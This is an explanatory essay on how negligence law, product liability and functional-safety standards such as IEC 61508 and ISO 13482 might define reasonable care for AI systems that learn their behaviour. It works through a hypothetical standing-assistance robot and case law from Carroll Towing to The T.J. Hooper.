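# Can technical standards define reasonable care for AI systems that learn their behaviour?

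## Reasonable care, technical standards and learned behaviour

Courts judge many accidents by whether the defendant took reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken. A defendant who took less care was negligent. A technical standard is a published document, usually written by a committee of experts, on how to design, build, test or manage something. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or a contract requires it. But when a machine injures someone, lawyers on both sides tend to cite the relevant standards, because standards record what engineers in the field thought a careful design needed.

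Until recently, almost all of those machines did what an engineer had written down in advance. Many AI systems instead learn their behaviour from training data, and it is an open question whether technical standards can still help define reasonable care for them. The answer depends partly on the law and partly on what happens during training.

### Negligence and the price of a precaution

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Its elements are duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is rarely hard to establish when the harm is physical. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the American rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, and notes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that already clearly applies to AI developers.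 English law looks similar. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, summarises a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology. The drafters found no conceptual reason why negligence should not apply to harms caused by AI.

A defendant breaches a duty of care by failing to take reasonable care, which is judged objectively. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, discuss *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. The defendant had built a hayrick that he thought was safe, although his neighbours repeatedly told him it was a fire risk. It caught fire by itself and damaged nearby buildings. He was liable, however sincere his opinion, because he had not managed his hay as a prudent person would. Agricultural engineers have since written standards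 for storing hay, but none had been published at the time, so the court could compare his conduct only with common practice.

A claimant must show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the defendant was careless and its product hurt someone. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer who skips safety tests before releasing a model that then gives physically harmful advice. The claimant must still show that running the tests would have made a difference, for instance because the developer would have seen the results and held the model back. Courts often relax this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong, but they do not drop it.

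The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an American appeal decided by the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines badly, and all six barges broke loose. A tanker's propeller holed the *Anna C*, and she sank. Tugs with pumps were close enough to have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

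Was the barge's owner careless to leave her unattended? Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

$$B < P \times L.$$

In an invented example, an attendant costs $10 a day and a breakaway would cause a loss of $25,000. In a crowded harbour in winter, the chance of a breakaway is 1 in 1,000 each day, so the expected loss is $25 a day and the owner ought to pay for the attendant. At a quiet mooring where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2.50 a day and the owner need not hire one.

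Hand accepted that the tug's men would have ignored any protest from the attendant, so having him aboard would have prevented only the sinking, not the breakaway. The right-hand side should therefore include only the loss that the precaution would avert. If an attendant averts a third of that $25, the benefit is a little over $8, which is less than his $10 wage. Modern economists do the calculation this way, comparing the cost of each extra bit of precaution with the extra harm it prevents. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand himself applied a somewhat different test.

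Hand offered the algebra to bring the idea "into relief" and did no arithmetic with it. He remarked that a barge must not be its attendant's prison, and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking. So the formula is better understood as a way to organise an argument than as a calculation that courts carry out. It also does not specify where the values of *P* and *B* come from. Industry practice is one obvious source, though Hand had held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can be careless.

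### When the product itself is at fault

An injured person can often sue over the state of the product instead of the maker's conduct. The American rule took its modern form in the 1960s, in section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law. The section, reproduced in CALI's free textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". Lawyers call this strict liability. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* later replaced the section with three categories of defect, which most courts now use.

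A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked bolt in one truck out of thousands. A design defect affects every unit. It exists when the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. A third kind of defect is inadequate instructions or warnings.

The first category, manufacturing defects, is hard to apply to machines that learn. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a jury had awarded $215,380 to the driver of a new pickup whose rear axle assembly had come apart. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. A claimant therefore needs to know what the maker planned. If every copy of a trained system has exactly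 the parameters the maker meant to install, a bad decision by one copy is hard to describe as a deviation. Ramakrishnan also doubts that flaws of this kind count as manufacturing defects.

That pushes most cases towards design and warnings, where the word "strict" is misleading. Asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed means weighing risks against the burden of avoiding them, which is close to Hand's question. Some American courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. Unlike negligence, product liability also applies only to products. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. In England, Whittaker explains, strict liability currently covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product such as a robot.

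### Who writes standards, and what they cover

None of this helps an engineer much in choosing a bolt, which is the kind of decision technical standards are meant to guide. A fairly elaborate bureaucracy produces these standards. The largest international standards body, ISO, has more than 250 active technical committees. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and the two follow shared procedures, the ISO/IEC Directives. Their members are national bodies, not companies or individual experts, so an American robot maker with views on a draft has to work through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits advisory groups to represent the country.

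Requests for ISO standards come from industries or other interested parties, such as consumer groups, usually through their national bodies, according to ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO*. The proposal then goes to a three-month vote. Under ISO's published rules, a simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the experts negotiate everything in it, including the definitions. Participating members also vote at later stages, while observing members may only comment. The aim is consensus, which here means the absence of sustained opposition on important points, not unanimity. An article in Quality Digest called the process "cumbersome, bureaucratic and time consuming" but still judged it favourably.

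Two features of this process matter in court. A finished standard contains what the participants could agree on, which may be less than the most careful of them wanted. Also, some ISO and IEC documents, including technical reports and publicly available specifications, go through a much shorter procedure than full standards do. Hurwitz and Lu add that standards have usually followed years of accidents and accumulated practice, whereas committees are writing AI standards before much of that experience exists.

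The kind of standard a defendant followed also matters. A product standard for walking frames, for example, might require a frame to carry a certain load without bending. A test standard sets out how to apply the load, where, and how many times, so that two laboratories get the same result, but it may not set a pass mark. A management-system standard requires the company to assign responsibilities, keep records, investigate complaints and audit itself, and an outside body can certify that it does. ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop or use AI, is a management-system standard. A company could hold a management-system certificate and still sell a frame that folds under a heavy user, although its complaints process should ideally pick this up.

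Under EU law, a harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a product meets the standard, authorities presume that it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and the EU's AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems.

Most standards have no such status, but they still have some legal effect. Frattone argues in *Reasonable AI and Other Creatures* (2022) that private, voluntary standards reach the courts through contracts and through open-ended terms such as "reasonableness" and "duty of care", which judges have to interpret.

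### Written rules and trained weights

Suppose an engineer programs a machine to stop if anything comes within 0.5 m of it. A colleague can read that rule and ask whether half a metre leaves enough room to brake. A tester can put a box at 0.49 m and see whether the machine stops. If the machine hits someone anyway, an investigator has a short list of explanations: the sensor failed, the code did not match the rule, or the rule was wrong. Large conventional programs are much messier and have surprised many of their authors, but they still contain rules that somebody wrote and that other people can compare with what the machine does.

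Now suppose the machine should stop only for people. Nobody knows how to write down what a person looks like to a camera, so the engineers train a neural network. They collect images, have annotators mark the people in them, and choose an objective, which is a numerical score for how far the network's answers are from the annotators'. The network is a large set of numbers called weights, which start out roughly random. As Ramakrishnan describes the procedure, an algorithm feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights so that the output will be slightly more accurate next time. It repeats this many times. At the end the engineers have their data, their objective and the resulting weights, but no line that defines a person.

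The rule "stop if a person is within 0.5 m" can still appear in the design documents and be approved by a reviewer, but how the system applies it now depends on the network's weights. If the network misses a man with a blanket over his legs, there is no faulty clause to correct. The engineers add pictures of people under blankets, retrain the network, and then have to check whether it now does worse on something else.

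Lawyers disagree about how much learned behaviour complicates negligence. In its consultation draft, described in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the UK taskforce acknowledged that it is hard to assess whether someone took reasonable care in programming when the software's functioning developed through autonomous and opaque processes. Ramakrishnan thinks such worries are probably overblown, at least for narrow systems like self-driving cars. Courts judge car makers by their policies, their release decisions and their vehicles' accident rates, and they decide cases about human error without examining the driver's neuroscience. That seems right, within limits, because people still made decisions about data, objectives, testing and release, and a court can ask whether they made them carefully. The court will then want to know what careful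 developers do, which technical standards have traditionally helped to establish.

### A robot that helps someone stand up

Suppose a home robot helps an older person rise from a chair. It has a camera and a padded arm for her to hold. A learned person detector uses the camera images to estimate where she is and how she is sitting. A learned assistance policy uses those estimates and the forces on the arm to set how fast to lift and when to ease off. Its developers trained the policy by trial and error, with high rewards for smooth rises and low rewards for lurches. A conventional force limiter cuts power to the arm whenever the force exceeds a fixed value, which an engineer chose and wrote down.

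One evening a woman takes hold of the arm and starts to get up. Halfway, her slipper slides on the rug and her weight shifts. The sensor readings resemble those of someone who has almost finished standing, so the policy reduces its support, as it did thousands of times in training with good results. She falls and breaks her hip. The force limiter worked correctly throughout, but it was designed to prevent excessive force, and she fell because the arm gave her too little support.

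Duty and damage are clear enough. On breach, her lawyer might argue that the maker should have run more trials with people who slip. The maker can price those trials, so *B* is roughly known. It is much harder to estimate how many falls they would have prevented, because that depends on how the robot would have behaved with retrained weights. The same uncertainty affects causation. A manufacturing defect claim looks weak, since her robot had the same weights as all the others. For a design defect, she would need a reasonable alternative, perhaps a policy trained on different data, or a written rule that the arm never eases off until both of the user's feet have been still for a second.

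Suppose the maker then gives the court a test report showing that the force limiter meets a product standard for robots of this type, and a certificate for its management system. Both are genuine, and the company did everything they describe. What would they prove about whether it took reasonable care?

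## What IEC 61508 and ISO 13482 require and how they gained legal weight

The force limiter on the standing-assistance robot is an ordinary safety device, and IEC 61508 applies to it. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system acting correctly when needed. ISO 13482 is narrower, covering non-medical robots that work close to people outside factories. A lawyer arguing about the woman's fall would probably cite both standards.

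IEC 61508 came out of a dispute over the use of software in safety systems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) recounts that until the 1980s, engineers built emergency shutdown logic from simple electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety specialists objected that software was harder to check, that its faults could stay hidden until an unusual condition triggered them, and that people could change it too easily. People now raise much the same objections to neural networks. The IEC published the standard in 1998 and revised it in 2010. A company claiming compliance must follow the first four of its seven parts, while the other three contain examples and guidance.

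### From a hazard to a number

Engineers first consider the machine without its safety systems. They list what could go wrong, how often, and how badly it could hurt people. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises too high about once a year, and the boiler would burst if nothing intervened. If the owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years, the risk must fall by a factor of 5,000. A mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten cuts the risk by a factor of 10. An electronic safety function, which reads a pressure sensor and shuts off the fuel, must cut it by the remaining factor of 500.

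The arithmetic for any such function is

$$\text{accident rate} = \text{demand rate} \times \text{PFD},$$

where the demand rate is how often the function has to act, and PFD is the average probability that it fails when it has to. The relief valve leaves the electronics with one demand every ten years. A PFD of 0.002 then gives one burst in 5,000 years.

That figure falls in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 2. SILs grade the reliability of a safety function from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

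| Level | Low demand: probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The middle column is for functions that have to act less than once a year on average, and the right-hand column is for those that act more often or run continuously as part of normal operation.

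Even tiny hourly failure rates add up across a fleet. If 10,000 robots each run for an hour a day, that is 3.65 million hours a year. Somewhere in the fleet, a SIL 2 force limiter could then fail dangerously as rarely as about once every three years or as often as nearly four times a year. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because an injury would also require the arm to push too hard while its limiter was out of action.

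A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a whole machine, so a robot can have a SIL 2 force limiter and dozens of other behaviours with no SIL.

The tolerable risk of one burst in 5,000 years also came from the boiler's owner, not from IEC 61508. Lundteigen explains that authorities, companies or society set the criteria for acceptable risk. In terms of Hand's formula, IEC 61508 gives engineers a disciplined way to estimate and reduce *P*, but doesn't specify how low *P* should be. Two makers could follow the standard equally well and sell machines with quite different accident rates. This limits how far it could define reasonable care, even for conventional machines.

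### Worn parts and built-in mistakes

Hardware wears out. A relay contact welds shut or a sensor drifts, and although nobody can predict when a particular unit will fail, engineers can estimate the rate from experience. The calculations behind the table deal with these random failures quite well, and adding a second sensor usually helps.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, the design or the software. If a programmer types "less than" where "greater than" should be, every copy of the product will fail whenever the same condition arises. A second computer running the same program will fail along with the first. No table lists failure rates for such mistakes, so the calculations mostly leave them out. IEC 61508 instead prescribes working methods, which become stricter as the SIL rises. The assumption is that a team using these methods will leave few enough mistakes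 behind.

A SIL 3 claim for a piece of software is mainly a claim about how people wrote and checked it, not a measurement of how often it fails. For conventional code, it is plausible to infer reliability from the methods used, since they are good at catching programmers' mistakes.

### Recommended and discouraged techniques

Part 3, on software, contains tables that grade techniques at each SIL as "highly recommended" (HR), "recommended" (R) or "not recommended" (NR), with a dash for no recommendation either way. *QP/C 8.1.3*, the manual of a commercial software framework, reproduces the definitions. A developer who skips an HR technique should record the reason and agree it with the assessor. A developer may still use an NR technique, but should record why.

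Most rows cover routine measures. In Lundteigen's adaptation of the table on programming languages, strongly typed languages, which let a compiler catch many errors before the program runs, are rated HR at every level. Systematic checks on error-prone parts of the language have a dash at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and HR at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Independent assessors then review the results. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers from an industry group called the 61508 Association, describes how the required rigour increases with the SIL. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, black-box testing based on judgement can be rigorous enough. At SIL 3, the evidence should meet objective criteria where these are available, such as a measure of how much of the code the tests exercised. SIL 4 requires the highest rigour available, which might mean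 a formal proof. The required independence of the assessor also increases, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

The checklist that goes with the guide shows how much of this depends on written requirements. The 61508 Association expects every software safety requirement to have its own identifier and to trace back to a requirement for the whole system. Assessors check a sample to make sure each one is precise and unambiguous. The test plan must list the input signals and expected outputs. Assessors should also follow up any sign that the team struggled to write a requirement, such as a clause that went through many versions. A requirement such as "Cut power above 150 newtons" would pass easily, while the team might have to revise "Ease off once the user is steady" many times.

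### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in one row of a table of software design techniques, alongside "fault correction". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reproduces the entry, which is marked NR (not recommended) for safety integrity levels (SIL) 2 to 4. For SIL 1, the table makes no recommendation for or against it, according to *AI at work* (2021).

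Part 7 describes the AI the committee had in mind as helping to forecast and correct faults, with rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". That sounds like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, and a neural network has no such rules to check. The row also concerns a system that reacts to its own faults while running, which could make it unpredictable when something has already gone wrong. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the row does not settle whether engineers may use a neural network for the control itself, rather than for correcting faults.

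Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The table is less strict, since a developer can still use a technique rated NR by documenting a justification. But her reasons come from another part of the software volume, which lists properties that safety software should have: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The specification of a trained system lies largely in its training data, and nobody can review its code in the usual way. She is probably right in practice, because a developer with a good argument can justify a technique that the table discourages, but will find it much harder to satisfy an assessor who wants to see the requirement that the network implements.

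Two accident-prevention specialists in Germany, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, reported just as bluntly that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, published their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*.

Braband and Schäbe propose fitting AI in by treating a network's errors as if they were random and giving the network a share of the dangerous failures that the SIL allows. If a function may fail once in a million hours, for example, half of that allowance might go to the hardware and half to the network. But the errors are also systematic in the ordinary sense. Because the robots share their weights, a sliding slipper that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in all of them. An average error rate is informative only if the test data resemble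 the homes where the robots are used, and Braband and Schäbe themselves insist on representative data.

### The third edition

Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

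The new Part 1 clarifies how AI fits into its scope, but the IEC says the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. A draft that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment shows which software the committee meant to cover, dividing software technology into three classes. The draft applies in full to class I, which is roughly software that engineers can develop and check with existing functional safety methods. It applies to class II only together with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not list class III among the software it applies to.

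A note in the same draft adds that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a class III network, which could mislead buyers because the grade would cover only the hardware and not the network's decisions, such as when to let go of someone's arm.

Whatever the final wording, a team with a learned component has extra work to do. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, list phases that existing functional safety standards do not cover, namely data preparation, training, validation of the trained model and, once it is in use, monitoring for changes in its inputs. They note that some of the older methods may still help.

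### What ISO 13482 adds

ISO 13482 is more product-specific than IEC 61508. The first edition, from 2014, covers three types of what ISO then called personal care robots. Mobile servant robots fetch and carry things. Physical assistant robots help a person move, either strapped to the body or unattached. Person carrier robots transport people. In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition, due to replace the first, as a final draft in the approval phase.

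A draft of that edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers service robots in personal and professional use. The committee dropped the clauses on person carriers, expanded those on wearable robots, and added new ones on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. The draft excludes medical devices, toys, industrial robots and anything faster than 20 km/h.

ISO 13482 requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order, taken from general machinery practice. If a gap in a robot's arm could crush a finger, the designer should first try to remove the gap. If that is not feasible, the designer should add a safeguard, such as a cover or a sensor that stops the arm. Warnings and other information for the user come last. The 2024 draft follows this order for nearly every hazard and usually ends with a clause on verification. The order resembles the test for a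 design defect in American law. If a maker printed a warning where a modest redesign would have removed the hazard, it departed from ISO 13482, and a claimant can use that departure to argue that a reasonable alternative design was available.

For control systems, ISO 13482 uses the performance levels of ISO 13849, a machinery standard, which run from *a* to *e*. They resemble SILs, and level *d* covers the same range of dangerous failures per hour as SIL 2. The 2014 edition assigns required levels to particular safety functions according to the type of robot, whereas IEC 61508 leaves the choice of SIL to whoever analyses the risk. In the 2024 draft, designers consider how severe an injury could be, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid it. An unsteady 85-year-old would be less able to do so. The draft also warns designers who rely on certain general standards,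 including one on how fast people approach machines, to consider whether the figures suit elderly people and children.

Both editions of ISO 13482 have a clause on autonomous decisions. In the 2014 text, a robot's wrong decisions must not create an unacceptable risk of harm, and the designer can meet this requirement by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. The draft covers the subject in clause 4.12, with the usual sequence of safe design, safeguards, information and verification. This clause fits a learned assistance policy best, but it sets only a general goal and doesn't specify how many simulated slips are enough.

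### The fall under both standards

Under the 2014 edition, the woman's robot was a physical assistant robot of the unattached type. The 2024 draft fits it less well, because the detailed clause on assistive forces is in the chapter on wearable robots and she was only holding the arm. The maker would have to work mainly from the general clauses on posture, physical contact and autonomous decisions. If the company had sold the robot as a medical device, different standards would have applied.

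A hazard analysis for this robot should identify at least two ways the arm could injure someone. It could push too hard, or it could give way too soon, which is a familiar risk when helping an older person out of a chair. The force limiter only addresses the risk of pushing too hard.

Lundteigen notes that when safety depends on a control function working continuously in normal operation, as it does in many machines, that function falls within functional safety. The assistance policy fits this description because the woman is safe only as long as it keeps holding her. The maker could try to claim a SIL or a performance level for the policy itself, but would need a written definition of "steady" and an assessor willing to accept trained weights as an implementation of it.

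Alternatively, it could leave the policy without a grade and put a conventional safety function around it. For example, it could use sensors in a foot plate to enforce the one-second rule that her lawyer might propose as an alternative design. Engineers can specify that rule, test it and calculate its failure rate. The robot would be clumsier, since it would also hold people who were ready to shuffle away, and someone would still have to show that one second is long enough. But both standards encourage this approach.

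A third possibility is that the analysts never listed the hazard. Every later document could still be in order. The force limiter's test report would be good evidence that the maker took care over excessive force, but it would not show whether the maker took care over falls. The woman's lawyer should ask for the hazard analysis before spending much time on the certificates.

### Britain and "reasonably practicable"

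Neither standard is a law, but IEC 61508 gained much of its weight in Britain through workplace safety law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people whom their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. They held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

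The British test is stricter than Hand's. Hand's formula would not require a barge owner to spend $10 a day to avert a little over $8 of expected loss. The British test probably would, because $10 is not grossly more than $8.

Few people want to repeat this exercise for every valve in a factory, so the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts from established good practice, which includes recognised standards. An employer who departs from them should expect to explain why the alternative is at least as effective. HSE published its own guidelines on programmable safety systems in 1987, and IEC 61508 later became a normal reference point for such systems. Following the standard also helps an employer in a prosecution, because the 1974 Act makes the accused employer prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

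HSE took part in the meetings that produced the assessors' guide described above, but a footnote states that it does not formally endorse the guide. The 61508 Association adds there that HSE's participation does not commit inspectors to accepting such an assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe, and that they may consider any other factors they think relevant. A British company that ignores IEC 61508 will therefore have to explain why, but following the standard only helps a company make its case and does not guarantee that inspectors will accept it.

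The 1974 Act would also help the injured woman only indirectly. It mainly covers work, so it would apply more naturally to a robot in a care home than to one she bought for herself. A breach of its general duties does not in itself entitle anyone to compensation. She would still have to prove negligence or a defect, with the standards as part of her evidence.

### European machinery law

The two standards have different status in the EU. IEC 61508 has been adopted as a European standard, EN 61508, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that it is not a harmonised standard under any EU product directive. A manufacturer can still cite the relevant parts to support a declaration of conformity, but they give it no presumption of conformity.

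EN ISO 13482:2014, by contrast, is a harmonised standard. The European Commission cited it in the Official Journal in 2014 under the Machinery Directive, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. A maker that follows it therefore gets a presumption of conformity with the directive. For most machines, the maker signs the declaration of conformity without an outside inspection, and the presumption means it has much less to argue to show that the machine complies.

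IEC 61508 gains legal weight indirectly, through ISO 13482. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 lists Part 1 of IEC 61508 among the documents designers need to apply the draft, along with ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, a machinery standard closely aligned with IEC 61508. An engineer who follows ISO 13482 to satisfy the directive will soon be using methods from IEC 61508.

The committee intends the second edition to keep this role. CEN's *Robotics* (2024), the European standards body's entry for the draft, links it to both the directive and the newer Machinery Regulation. But the presumption covers only the legal requirements that an annex to the standard matches to its clauses. It concerns whether a company may sell the robot, not whether the company owes compensation after an accident.

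The legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and several co-authors have studied ISO 13482 as a form of private regulation. They worry that standards committees do work that would otherwise fall to legislators, and that they concentrate on physical safety when a robot in someone's home also raises questions of privacy and dignity. ISO's 2024 draft partly addresses the second concern with clauses on data privacy and mental stress, although its scope is still "limited primarily to human safety". That narrow focus is not much of a problem when the injury is a broken hip. The first concern matters more, because if a judge treats the committee's choices as the measure of reasonable care, people whom the woman had no part in choosing have decided how much protection she was owed.

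### Certificates and contracts

Japan began certifying care robots early. A publicly funded programme tested service robots at a safety centre in Tsukuba while ISO 13482 was still being drafted. In 2013 the Japan Quality Assurance Organization certified HAL, a wearable robot made by Cyberdyne, against the draft. The following year it certified Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed that turns into a wheelchair, against the finished standard. Certification was voluntary, but it gave cautious buyers such as care homes something to rely on and gave competitors a reason to get certified too.

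In the foreword to its 2025 draft of Part 4, the IEC describes its publications as recommendations, disclaims liability for any injury that results from relying on them, and leaves all certification to independent bodies. Companies such as TÜV Rheinland and exida do this work, and their customers are mostly manufacturers. Lundteigen attributes this to the process industry's own standard, IEC 61511, which largely assumes that plant owners and engineering firms will build their safety systems from products that are already certified or have a documented record of use.

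Contracts can make a voluntary standard compulsory for the parties. If a hospital's purchase contract specifies a SIL 2 force limiter and the supplier delivers a SIL 1 limiter, the hospital can sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone was careless. Public buyers can likewise make ISO 13482 compulsory by asking for a certificate in a tender. Certification bodies also add some pressure, and Myklebust and colleagues expect them to "require" technical reports and specifications on AI as well as full standards. But the person who falls is usually not a party to the purchase contract and so cannot sue on its terms.

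No well-known judgment in any country depends on ISO 13482. A local ruling or a private settlement could easily have attracted little attention, and care robots are still fairly rare. For now, anyone predicting how a court would treat the maker's documents has to reason from cases about other products and standards.

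## The view that standards are evidence and courts decide

Under most of those cases, lawyers may tell a jury which technical standards a company followed, but the judge or jury decides whether the company took reasonable care. The best argument for this rule is that an industry should not be able to set its own legal duty.

Suppose ten companies make standing-assistance robots. A foot plate with sensors would add $50 to the cost of each robot and prevent $200 of expected injuries, so Hand's formula requires it. But if common practice defined reasonable care, none of the ten would be liable as long as they all left it out. The first company to add a foot plate would pay for it and gain no extra legal protection. The ten companies would probably also employ many of the engineers on the standards committee.

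Even well-meaning engineers can set a standard too low, because they know what a foot plate costs and the people who will fall have no part in writing the standard. Harry Philo, an American lawyer for injured people, put it more harshly in 1965 when he called codes and standards "a compromise between the safe and unsafe practice". In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant (2025) quotes Philo but replies that committees often include academics and officials as well. He proposes making compliance a partial shield against liability.

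### The tugs without working radios

The leading case, about weather forecasts, began in March 1928, when the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. At about midnight on the 8th they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only shelter before New York, in fair weather. By noon the next day they were in a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak and sank after the tugs had taken off the crews.

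Four other tugs had set out with similar tows and had taken shelter behind the breakwater. Three of their masters testified, and the trial judge found that radio forecasts had persuaded them to go in. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these belonged to the masters, not the tugs' owner. One was home-made, and neither worked properly. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts.

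In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* (1931), one master testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios. The trial judge, Coxe, concluded that the practice was almost universal and that the tugs' owner therefore had a duty to supply working sets. On this reasoning, industry practice still set the standard of care, and Coxe held the owner responsible for falling below it.

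The owner appealed, and Judge Hand, unlike the lower court, found that only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, while the rest relied on whatever their crews brought aboard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he nevertheless held the owner liable. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful new equipment, so courts must in the end decide what the law requires. He also stressed that an adequate radio cost little and that a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could barely manoeuvre. These considerations roughly correspond to *B*, *P* and *L* in the formula he wrote 15 years later.

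The owner of the tugs did not bear the whole loss, because the barges had been in poor condition and their pumps had failed.

Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. He thought a court could then simply side with the more careful owners. Lawyers often cite the case as one in which a court overruled an industry's custom, but that is slightly misleading. Hand's famous sentences about a lagging industry went further than the decision required, and the case involved no written standard.

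Later courts went further. According to Syfert's index, 250 opinions cite *The T.J. Hooper*. One quotes *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), in which a federal appeal court repeated that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" in negligence. Another cites *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test people that young.

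*Helling* is unusual because American courts normally judge doctors by the practice of their own profession. An AI developer might ask for the same deference. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will grant it because AI engineers, unlike doctors, do not belong to a licensed profession that disciplines its members.

### Obeying a safety law

The tugs' owner also argued, correctly, that no statute required tugs to carry radio receivers. But the federal radio law covered only ships carrying 50 or more people, and Hand pointed out that it concerned transmitters for calling for help. Congress had not considered whether tugs needed receivers for weather forecasts.

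A company has a better argument if it obeyed a safety law that does cover its product, but it can still lose. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, as summarised by the law firm Carr Maloney (2019), compliance with a statute or regulation does not prevent a finding of negligence where a reasonable person would take additional precautions. The rule goes back to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), in which the US Supreme Court let a jury consider whether a railway should have done more at a dangerous crossing than the law required. Legislators have to write one rule for many crossings, some much more dangerous than others.

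Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which Hurwitz and Lu reproduce, applies the same idea to defective designs and warnings. A product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury may consider this but can still find it defective.

The corresponding rule in negligence is negligence per se. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect a class of people that includes the victim. A reasonable attempt to comply is one such excuse. A claimant relying on this rule does not have to persuade the jury that a careful person would have obeyed the statute.

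Breaching a voluntary standard does not normally establish negligence by itself. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a case Hurwitz and Lu discuss, the court used an electricity company's breach of a federal permit condition in its analysis of negligence per se, but treated the industry's safety code and the company's internal standards only as evidence. Departing from ISO 13482 would therefore not automatically make a robot maker negligent in an American court, unless an agency had copied the relevant clause into a regulation.

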